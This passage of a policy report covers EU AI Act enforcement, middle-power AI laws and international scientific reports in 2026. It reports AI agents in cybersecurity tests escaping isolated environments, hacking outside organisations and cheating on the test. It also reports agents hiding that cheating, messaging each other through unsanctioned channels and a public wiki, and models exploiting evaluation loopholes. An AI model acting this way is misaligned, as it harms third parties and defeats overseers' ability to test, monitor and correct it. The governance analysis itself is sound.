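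The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* observed that the delay did not affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. Those powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibilities. The Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. From 2 December 2026 it shares responsibility with national authorities for a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Fines for breaching the ban can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking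 the model rules is less than half that.

This new ban can also affect how general image generators are trained. It covers a generator if such images are a foreseeable result of its design and its safeguards do not reliably prevent them. William Fry's examples of suitable safeguards include removing material from the training data and training the model to refuse.

### What the Commission knew about the July incidents

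In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and the other was a more capable model that it had not yet released, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

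On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. This happened because Irregular, a company that ran the tests with Anthropic, had set up the environment wrongly and left Claude with a real internet connection in what should have been a simulation. Claude then got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

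Commission officials said that each company had briefed them before its case became public, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, so the companies had both legal and diplomatic reasons to come forward.

The Commission could do very little with the information that month, because its enforcement powers did not start until 2 August. It was in a similar position over Mythos, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse it, but in late July the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests. It wanted to ensure that the tests did not endanger essential infrastructure or reveal anything sensitive to Anthropic. From 2 August it could have demanded access under Article 92.

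Companies have been less consistent about reporting since then. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had used the wiki for weeks to leave results and hints for one another. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

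Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's rules with California's, which found that neither requires reports of near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. Adding up matters in a case like the wiki, where agents averaged fewer than five edits each but, strangely, thousands of them were editing.

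The AI Office has other ways to learn of incidents. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model. The German wiki was also publicly visible. But the office would probably learn of an incident that stays inside a company's network only if the company or one of its employees reported it.

### The first four months of enforcement

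The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

Some of the requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not named the recipients.

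In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. According to KultureGeek, each company received two requests in total, and their replies arrived on 24 November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

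The next step would be formal proceedings, which the Commission plans to open against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and it was still assessing the replies on 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

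If a case opens, much of it will depend on the exclusion for research before a model reaches the market. The companies could argue that the incidents happened during internal testing, which the Act does not cover. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. The companies' argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that argument succeeds completely, the EU will have little say over what developers do with their most capable models before release, which is when these incidents happened.

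The AI Office is also small for this work. Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff in the whole office, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. More than 30 companies are being questioned about training data alone, or about one for each compliance official. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

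Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Commission should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers of the most capable models. The August requests spread that staff more widely. There is a case for this, since copyright holders also have rights under the Act, but it leaves fewer people to investigate a model that has escaped its test environment.

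### Does the Brussels Effect work for AI models?

The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run separate versions of their products. If it works for AI, the EU is in effect regulating frontier models for the whole world. Otherwise, the rules give Europeans better documentation but don't change the models available elsewhere.

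Schwab and colleagues set out two views on whether the EU's AI rules will change what companies do elsewhere. Christoph (2026) contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere, so a company can give European customers the full documentation and give others the minimum at very little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The Code would then set the minimum for signatories worldwide.

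These positions differ less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU ever requires changes to the model. The answer can also vary by duty.

| Duty | Could a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documentation for the AI Office | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | No, because anyone can read it |
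| Copyright policy | Not where it changes what goes into training |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No, if the same model is sold everywhere |
| Reducing risks by retraining the model | Only by keeping two versions |
| Reducing risks with filters around the model | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes |
| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, because a stolen copy works anywhere |

Christoph is right about most of the documents. For example, California's law and the AI Act use different categories of harm for incident reports, so a company has to work out separately what it must report under each. Iradukunda is right about testing and security, which a company does once for a model that it sells everywhere. Iradukunda's argument is weaker for filters. A developer can often block dangerous answers with a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and can switch that program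 on in only one region. A company might also release a model late in Europe, or not at all, if the changes cost more than the market is worth.

The July incidents are a good test case because they happened before there was any question of separate European and American versions. If the Commission got OpenAI to isolate its test environments properly, Hugging Face would be safer in the United States too, since OpenAI would probably not secure its tests only for Europe.

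But a change in OpenAI's testing would not prove that Brussels caused it. OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to fix the problem, and American lawmakers responded to the Hugging Face hack by proposing that developers be able to shut their models down in an emergency. Evidence of a Brussels Effect would be a change that a developer made because of the EU's rules and then applied outside the EU. The first four months of enforcement have not produced a clear example, though by Iradukunda's reasoning, one is fairly likely in testing and security.

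### Leicht's objection

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* accepts that the EU's rules can reach into development. If a company has to change how it develops a model to sell it in a vital market, the market rule is in effect a rule about development. Leicht also calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool. His objection is political. If any requirement becomes a real nuisance to a frontier developer, the developer can get around it by turning to the US government and using its own economic weight. On this view, the EU can enforce its rules only while they place little burden on the companies.

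Leicht thinks the GDPR succeeded because officials negotiated it when few politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted before opposition could form. AI has no such quiet period, in this view, because governments already treat it as a strategic matter and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on American companies. Leicht also thinks that trying to repeat the GDPR's success with AI does harm, because it makes safety rules look like a European import to American voters and uses up bargaining power that European governments need for their own interests.

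The enforcement record does not refute this, because the Commission has not yet done anything burdensome. Answering a request for information takes lawyers and engineers some time, but it doesn't delay a release or change a model. Leicht's prediction has not come true yet either. Trump has threatened to retaliate against the EU for its fines on American technology companies, but the Commission is still preparing proceedings against two of the most prominent of these companies.

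Leicht's description of the Act as repeatedly delayed is only partly right. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI but kept its rules for frontier developers on schedule. That is nearly the opposite of Leicht's advice to concentrate on how people deploy AI. If American pressure decided which rules to delay, the rules for frontier developers would be expected to go first, since they apply mainly to American companies. They may have survived because they had burdened those companies so little, which would be consistent with Leicht's view. Even so, the EU passed up its best opportunity to retreat from them without admitting it.

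Public attention may also help the Commission. In Europe, it would be awkward for the Commission to drop a case about AI agents that hacked four organisations. Washington would also find it harder to present such a case as an attack on free enterprise, because one of the victims was American. Leicht expects public attention to harden opposition to European rules, and among American politicians it probably will. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years, and the decision on whether to open proceedings falls within that period.

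Of the possible outcomes, a settlement would provide the least evidence about Leicht's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise to isolate their tests better and report incidents sooner, and the Commission could make those promises binding. That would be a real achievement, because two frontier developers would have enforceable European duties about how they test unreleased models. But those duties would burden them little, so they would have no reason to ask Washington for help. Leicht's claim would be properly tested only if a developer refused and the Commission had to choose between backing down and restricting a model that European businesses use every day.

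## AI laws in South Korea, Japan and other middle powers

A developer that found the EU's rules too costly could stop selling its models in Europe. That choice would be much harder if South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Singapore required the same tests and reports, because avoiding them would mean leaving most of its large foreign markets.

These six countries do not have common AI rules yet. Their governments have written a great deal about the same risks, but only South Korea has a law that ties duties to how powerful a model is. It has delayed most enforcement of that law until at least January 2027.

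### How Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions

Much of the evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, whose team spent June and July 2026 reading the laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks
- testing models and checking claims about them
- banning certain uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
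- reporting serious incidents

Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions, usually one per section of a document, and recorded who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document was legally binding. Most earlier comparisons listed each country's documents. Counting documents can be misleading because a single document can contain both a strict duty and a vague hope.

The team also recorded a confirmed absence when a researcher had searched all the relevant sources for a country and found no rule in one of the four areas, and an outside expert knew of none either. This distinguishes cases where the team found no rule from cases where nobody looked. The final dataset has 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences.

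### The same subjects, with little legal force

On paper, coverage looks broad. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have them in all four. (The paper's conclusion says fifteen instead of sixteen. The difference is probably Germany, whose own documents cover two areas but which gets the other two from EU law.)

A jurisdiction counts as covering an area if it has even one provision there, including one in a bill. Chile covers three areas entirely through a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area, and none of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law.

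Across the whole dataset, 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of these, with 26 and 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Binding duties on developers are even rarer. Only six of 136 provisions on testing and verification are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but they later count Article 30 of South Korea's law as such a requirement. The abstract looks right, because the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates that article's heading as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests that the article offers companies support for testing rather than requiring it.

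No developer outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents. Of the 127 bans in the dataset, 90 apply to a use of AI, 24 to something a system can do and 13 to a harmful result. The focus on uses is a weakness because a government can test for a dangerous ability before a model is released, but can punish misuse only after it happens. Only one ban covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

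Many governments rely on existing regulators to oversee AI. This approach works quickly and needs no new law, because a bank, for example, will usually follow its supervisor's guidance on AI to keep its licence. But the guidance applies only to firms the supervisor licenses, and those firms often have to report only familiar problems such as data breaches, outages or suspicious payments. A model could fail badly without causing any of these, and then nobody would have to report it.

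Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, helped extract 471 of the study's 587 records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text. Nobody on the team read Korean well, so the findings on South Korea relied on machine translation and outside experts. The team left out defence and national security, where governments may have stricter unpublished rules. It also based its four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than it might by another measure. These limits are unlikely to explain why so few rules elsewhere are binding.

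Leicht advises middle powers to regulate how people deploy models, and Schwab and colleagues observe that most of them already do. A government may leave developers alone because it has no power over them, but it may also do so because it hopes to attract them or because its existing regulators deal only with banks, hospitals and online platforms. Schwab and colleagues favour the last explanation, but only as a hypothesis.

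### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after a committee had merged some twenty competing bills. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, with support for data centres, training data and start-ups. The rest regulates three kinds of AI, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*:

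- **Generative AI.** Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces, especially realistic fakes.
- **High-impact AI.** Companies that offer AI for sensitive purposes need a risk management plan, human oversight and a way to explain results.
- **High-performance AI.** Companies with the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

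The long list of sensitive purposes includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and student assessment, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the government applies the category only to fully automated systems and said in January 2026 that no service in the country fell into it.

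For frontier developers, the rules on high-performance AI matter most. The Act left the threshold to a decree, which covers a model only if it took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. In the EU, crossing the lower threshold of 10^25 operations is normally enough.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the EU's threshold but only half of South Korea's:

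10^25 < 5 × 10^25 < 10^26

A company whose model is above the EU threshold but below the Korean one would normally have to evaluate the model and report serious incidents in the EU, but would have no duties under the Korean rules on high-performance AI. A model above both thresholds could still fall outside the Korean rules if it did not use the latest technology. A company that sells in both places therefore has to check each set of rules separately, since complying with one is little indication that it complies with the other.

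When the Act took effect, the Korean government believed that no model anywhere met all three conditions for frontier models, according to The Korea Herald. Stronger models released during 2026 may meet them.

The Act applies to companies abroad if their activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no office in the country may also have to appoint a representative there. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commerce Department, meeting any one of these conditions can be enough:

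- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over three months
- an earlier fine for ignoring one of the ministry's orders

Officials expect the rule to affect only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI, according to Cho's *Could you be fined for AI content?* (2026). A representative gives the ministry somebody to question and serve with an order. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company with a very dangerous model and few Korean users would not need a representative. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, criticises the Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025).

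The ministry can inspect a company's premises, demand data and order it to stop breaking the law. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with just enough total revenue to need a representative, that is:

30 million won ÷ 1 trillion won = 0.003%

The company would earn that back in about sixteen minutes. The maximum fine under the EU's rules for AI models equals about eleven days of a large developer's sales.

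Accounts differ on what can lead to a fine. The Future of Privacy Forum says a company can be fined for ignoring an order, failing to tell users about AI, or failing to appoint a representative. The Korea Herald reports that fines follow only when a company ignores an order. On either account, a developer could not be fined for failing to assess the risks of its largest model unless it also ignored a ministry order.

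The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The grace period will end no earlier than January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions.

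The Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. South Korea's financial supervisor asks financial companies to report an AI incident as soon as it might threaten the wider system. This is more demanding than most rules because no harm has to occur first, but it is voluntary and applies only to the financial industry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice under the Act that would require companies with the largest models to report serious incidents within seven days. The ministry was still consulting on a notice for these companies in the summer of 2026. A seven-day deadline would be clearer than "without undue delay", the standard in the EU's model rules.

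Korean companies are also unsure what the law expects of them. The Act gives little detail on which company in a supply chain has which duty, and the ministry's guidelines on this are not binding, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. In July 2026, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* reported that businesses were still raising concerns about how to tell whether AI counts as high-impact. Four months later, 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reported critics' complaints that nobody knew who should be held responsible for an accident caused by AI acting on its own, or how victims could get compensation.

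American trade officials have responded to the Act practically. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to check whether the Act covers their products before they enter the Korean market, and still calls the country attractive. This fits Kratsios's position that each government should regulate for its own people. It also has little downside for the United States while the law has barely affected American developers.

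### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September. Its main aim is to get more people and companies to develop and use AI. The act set up a headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, and requires it to write a national plan.

Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. The Act sets no compute threshold, does not require foreign companies to appoint a representative, and contains no fines or other penalties for developers that ignore the advice.

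As written, the Korean law is much stricter than Japan's. But the difference may be smaller in practice, because South Korea is not yet enforcing its law and Japanese companies often treat official advice as an order. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. It named no company, but everybody knew which supplier it was about.

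Government purchasing also puts pressure on AI companies. A 2026 guideline calls for Japanese ministries to check generative AI before they start using it and again after a major model update. A company that refuses the checks loses the sale. Suppliers have to provide the same evidence wherever their models were built, so the guideline does not favour Japanese companies.

This kind of pressure works best on companies that depend on a ministry's goodwill. A Japanese telecommunications company will need permits and contracts for decades. An American frontier developer has less to lose unless it wants to sell to the Japanese government, and then the checks apply to the product it is selling, not to the models it is still developing. One expert's account is also limited evidence of how a country's companies behave. It is a good reason not to dismiss Japan's approach, but it gives little reason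 to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to change how they train models because of it.

### Canada, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Canada, India and Singapore rely mostly on documents that companies can ignore without breaking the law. The table draws on Schwab and colleagues.

| Country | Main approach | Binding rules | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Government research and testing, and a voluntary code | A few, none requiring developers to test models | No duty |
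| India | National guidelines, and existing rules on cybersecurity and online platforms | One set of rules, for online platforms | Five provisions, none aimed at developers |
| Singapore | Published testing methods that companies may use | Three laws, none requiring developers to test models | Recommended for incidents above a threshold that has not been set |

A Canadian expert told the team that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies bring AI to market. This supports the second explanation for why governments leave developers alone, which is that they hope to attract them.

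India has a different reason for some of its restraint, which is to encourage companies to report AI incidents. Its guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report without fear of punishment. This may well make companies more honest, and OpenAI's patchy reporting to the EU suggests that fines alone do not guarantee full disclosure. But because reporting would be voluntary, the database will miss the incidents that companies most want to hide.

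The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, of which twelve are binding. All twelve come from the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

### The Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima Process is based on the idea that countries with such different laws can still ask companies for the same information. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the process in May 2023, while Japan held the chair, and that October it published a code of conduct for companies building the most advanced AI systems. The code asks developers to test for risks before and after release, explain what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect their models from theft.

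Schwab and colleagues describe the Hiroshima Process as the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by what AI systems can do. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they study belong to a wider group that supports the process, but few have written this capability-based approach into law.

Since early 2025, developers have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them by inspecting the companies or testing their models.

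Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive say over international AI commitments, even where companies take part. That fits how the G7 wrote the code, but companies decide whether to answer the questionnaire and what to disclose, so they largely determine how much the public learns from it.

The reports are still somewhat useful because a company can describe its safety practices once for many governments, and outsiders can compare companies or notice when one drops a promise. But Hugging Face would not have learned from a questionnaire about procedures that OpenAI's models were about to break in.

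The United States, a G7 member, took part in the Hiroshima Process from the start and helped write its code. The middle powers therefore have an existing arrangement to maintain, which Keohane thought was easier than creating one. Keeping it going takes little more than a questionnaire, a website and companies willing to answer.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI. It opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's rules to those companies or by taking other measures.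 The convention does not cover national defence.

The United Kingdom, the EU and the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration, before Washington rejected global governance of AI. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the convention, but India, Singapore and South Korea were not among them.

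Signing the convention does not bind a country to carry it out. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025, none had.

Ratifying the convention would change little for frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count because it deals with AI in general and contains nothing specific to the abilities of general-purpose models. A government could meet its obligations under the convention without American help by adopting good rules for its police, courts and welfare offices, but those rules would not affect how a company in California trains its models.

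### Which gaps a government can close alone

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can repair much of their own law, mostly through small changes, before they agree internationally on which AI abilities to ban. More than half of the 127 bans do not specify who should look for breaches, so a government could appoint someone. It could also require an accredited outside body to do checks that companies now do themselves. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, introduced bans in 2023 and added a certification scheme to them in 2026.

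Governments could also give their testing institutes more power. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can make a company act on the results. A government that does not want to give its institute that power could instead send its incident records to the AI Office. But the better-funded partner would probably decide what to investigate, and the AI Office could restrict a model only in Europe.

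The argument is convincing for hospitals, banks and public offices, because governments already have authority over them, but less so for frontier developers. Canada's parliament could pass a law letting the country's AI safety institute demand access to any model sold there, but a developer could then withhold its models from Canada.

South Korea is best placed to test how much one country can do. It already has a law that covers the largest models and a ministry with the power to inspect companies. In November 2026 its national AI committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The government could finish the rules on incident reports, let the grace period end and raise the maximum fine, which now equals a few minutes' revenue for a large AI company, without another country's consent.

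## Scientific consensus: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Middle powers can publish a scientific report without passing a law or threatening to close a market. Three such reports came out in the first seven months of 2026. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, covers the risks of the most capable models. The US government declined to back it. A UN panel's report covers the benefits and harms of AI more broadly, and the US government voted against appointing the panel. The Singapore Consensus lists what safety researchers should study next, and no US government agency contributed to it. US researchers and companies took part in all three.

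### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first edition, published in January 2025, and the second, published in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Nine of the secretariat's fourteen members work there, and the other five work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

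According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early versions. A combined draft then goes to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and government-nominated experts. The writers accept the comments they think appropriate. The government nominees give only technical feedback, so they cannot block a sentence. Bengio has final responsibility.

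The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) lists one expert nominated by each of 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. All eight middle powers and China nominated one, but the United States is not on the list. Nominating an expert is a fairly weak form of backing, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government. The UK and India went a little further, with a minister from each writing a foreword.

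### What the 2026 edition found

One of the International AI Safety Report's main findings is that safety tests have become less reliable. Models distinguish tests from real use more often, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Another is that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

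Bengio and colleagues were more reassuring about loss of control, which they defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that current systems were not capable enough for this to happen, but were improving in relevant areas.

The International AI Safety Report records where experts disagree instead of giving policymakers a single forecast, which would have hidden how far apart the experts are. On jobs, it reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think widespread automation could sharply reduce employment and wages. For AI progress up to 2030, it uses four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. It also separates risks with solid evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those that rest on laboratory studies and theory.

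An annual report is slow for this subject, so the International AI Safety Report added shorter "Key Updates" between editions in 2025, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explains. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out that November and covered safeguards and risk management. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (AAP) says that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during the year, but that nobody could say how well the frameworks worked. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of July 2026.

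### Why the United States is missing

The first edition named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to put their country's name to the final version. Their reasons are unclear. They may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The second explanation seems more likely, because the following week the United States also opposed the UN panel, which had not yet written anything.

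The change had little visible effect on who did the work. The writers include researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. But the report lost a government's endorsement, and Bengio thought wider agreement would have been better. American officials can still read the report, but they can ignore it more easily than one that carries their department's name.

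### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The panel is meant to publish a report every year, with shorter briefs in between, and to inform policy without prescribing it.

The recorded vote came six months later, when the Assembly appointed the members. The Secretary-General had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States asked for a vote and objected to the panel's creation. According to the United Nations record, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly has 193 members, according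 to Newsday, so 72 did not vote. Of the eight middle powers, the EU has no vote, and none of the seven countries voted against the appointments or abstained.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries. Two members are from the United States, two from China and two from Germany. Each of the seven middle-power countries has one, as do Russia and Iran. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

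The UN panel's secretariat says its work could not have gone ahead without four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation. One government commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Both efforts had fewer backers than the six payers in the worked example, which fits Snidal's small-group argument.

### The first UN report and the Hugging Face brief

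The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Much of the report is about who has power over AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents disobeying instructions were accumulating.

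*The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) describes a less familiar kind of harm, the mistranslation of medical terms. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The members describe the report as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. This let 40 people finish in three months, but a reader cannot tell who disagreed with what.

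The first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026 and dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents. They hid their attempts to cheat on the cybersecurity test, and some "sacrificed" themselves for the group.

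Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's main distinction, which is between two kinds of AI failure. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge gets safer as it becomes more competent, but one that pursues a goal its developers never gave it may become more dangerous, since better planning helps it reach that goal. The panel put the Hugging Face case in the second group because the agents worked together to cheat and went to great lengths to hide it.

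*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws two lessons from one incident. The immediate one is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The first is better supported, because the agents did get out through failures in network isolation, passwords and monitoring. A single incident is weaker evidence about training in general, although Bengio pointed out that it was not the only observation of its kind.

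The brief does not reverse the reassuring finding from February, because the two texts define loss of control differently. In the brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The February definition sets a higher bar, that people have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI's agents were eventually stopped, so the incident does not meet the February definition. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control either, but it warned against treating uncertainty about that risk as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

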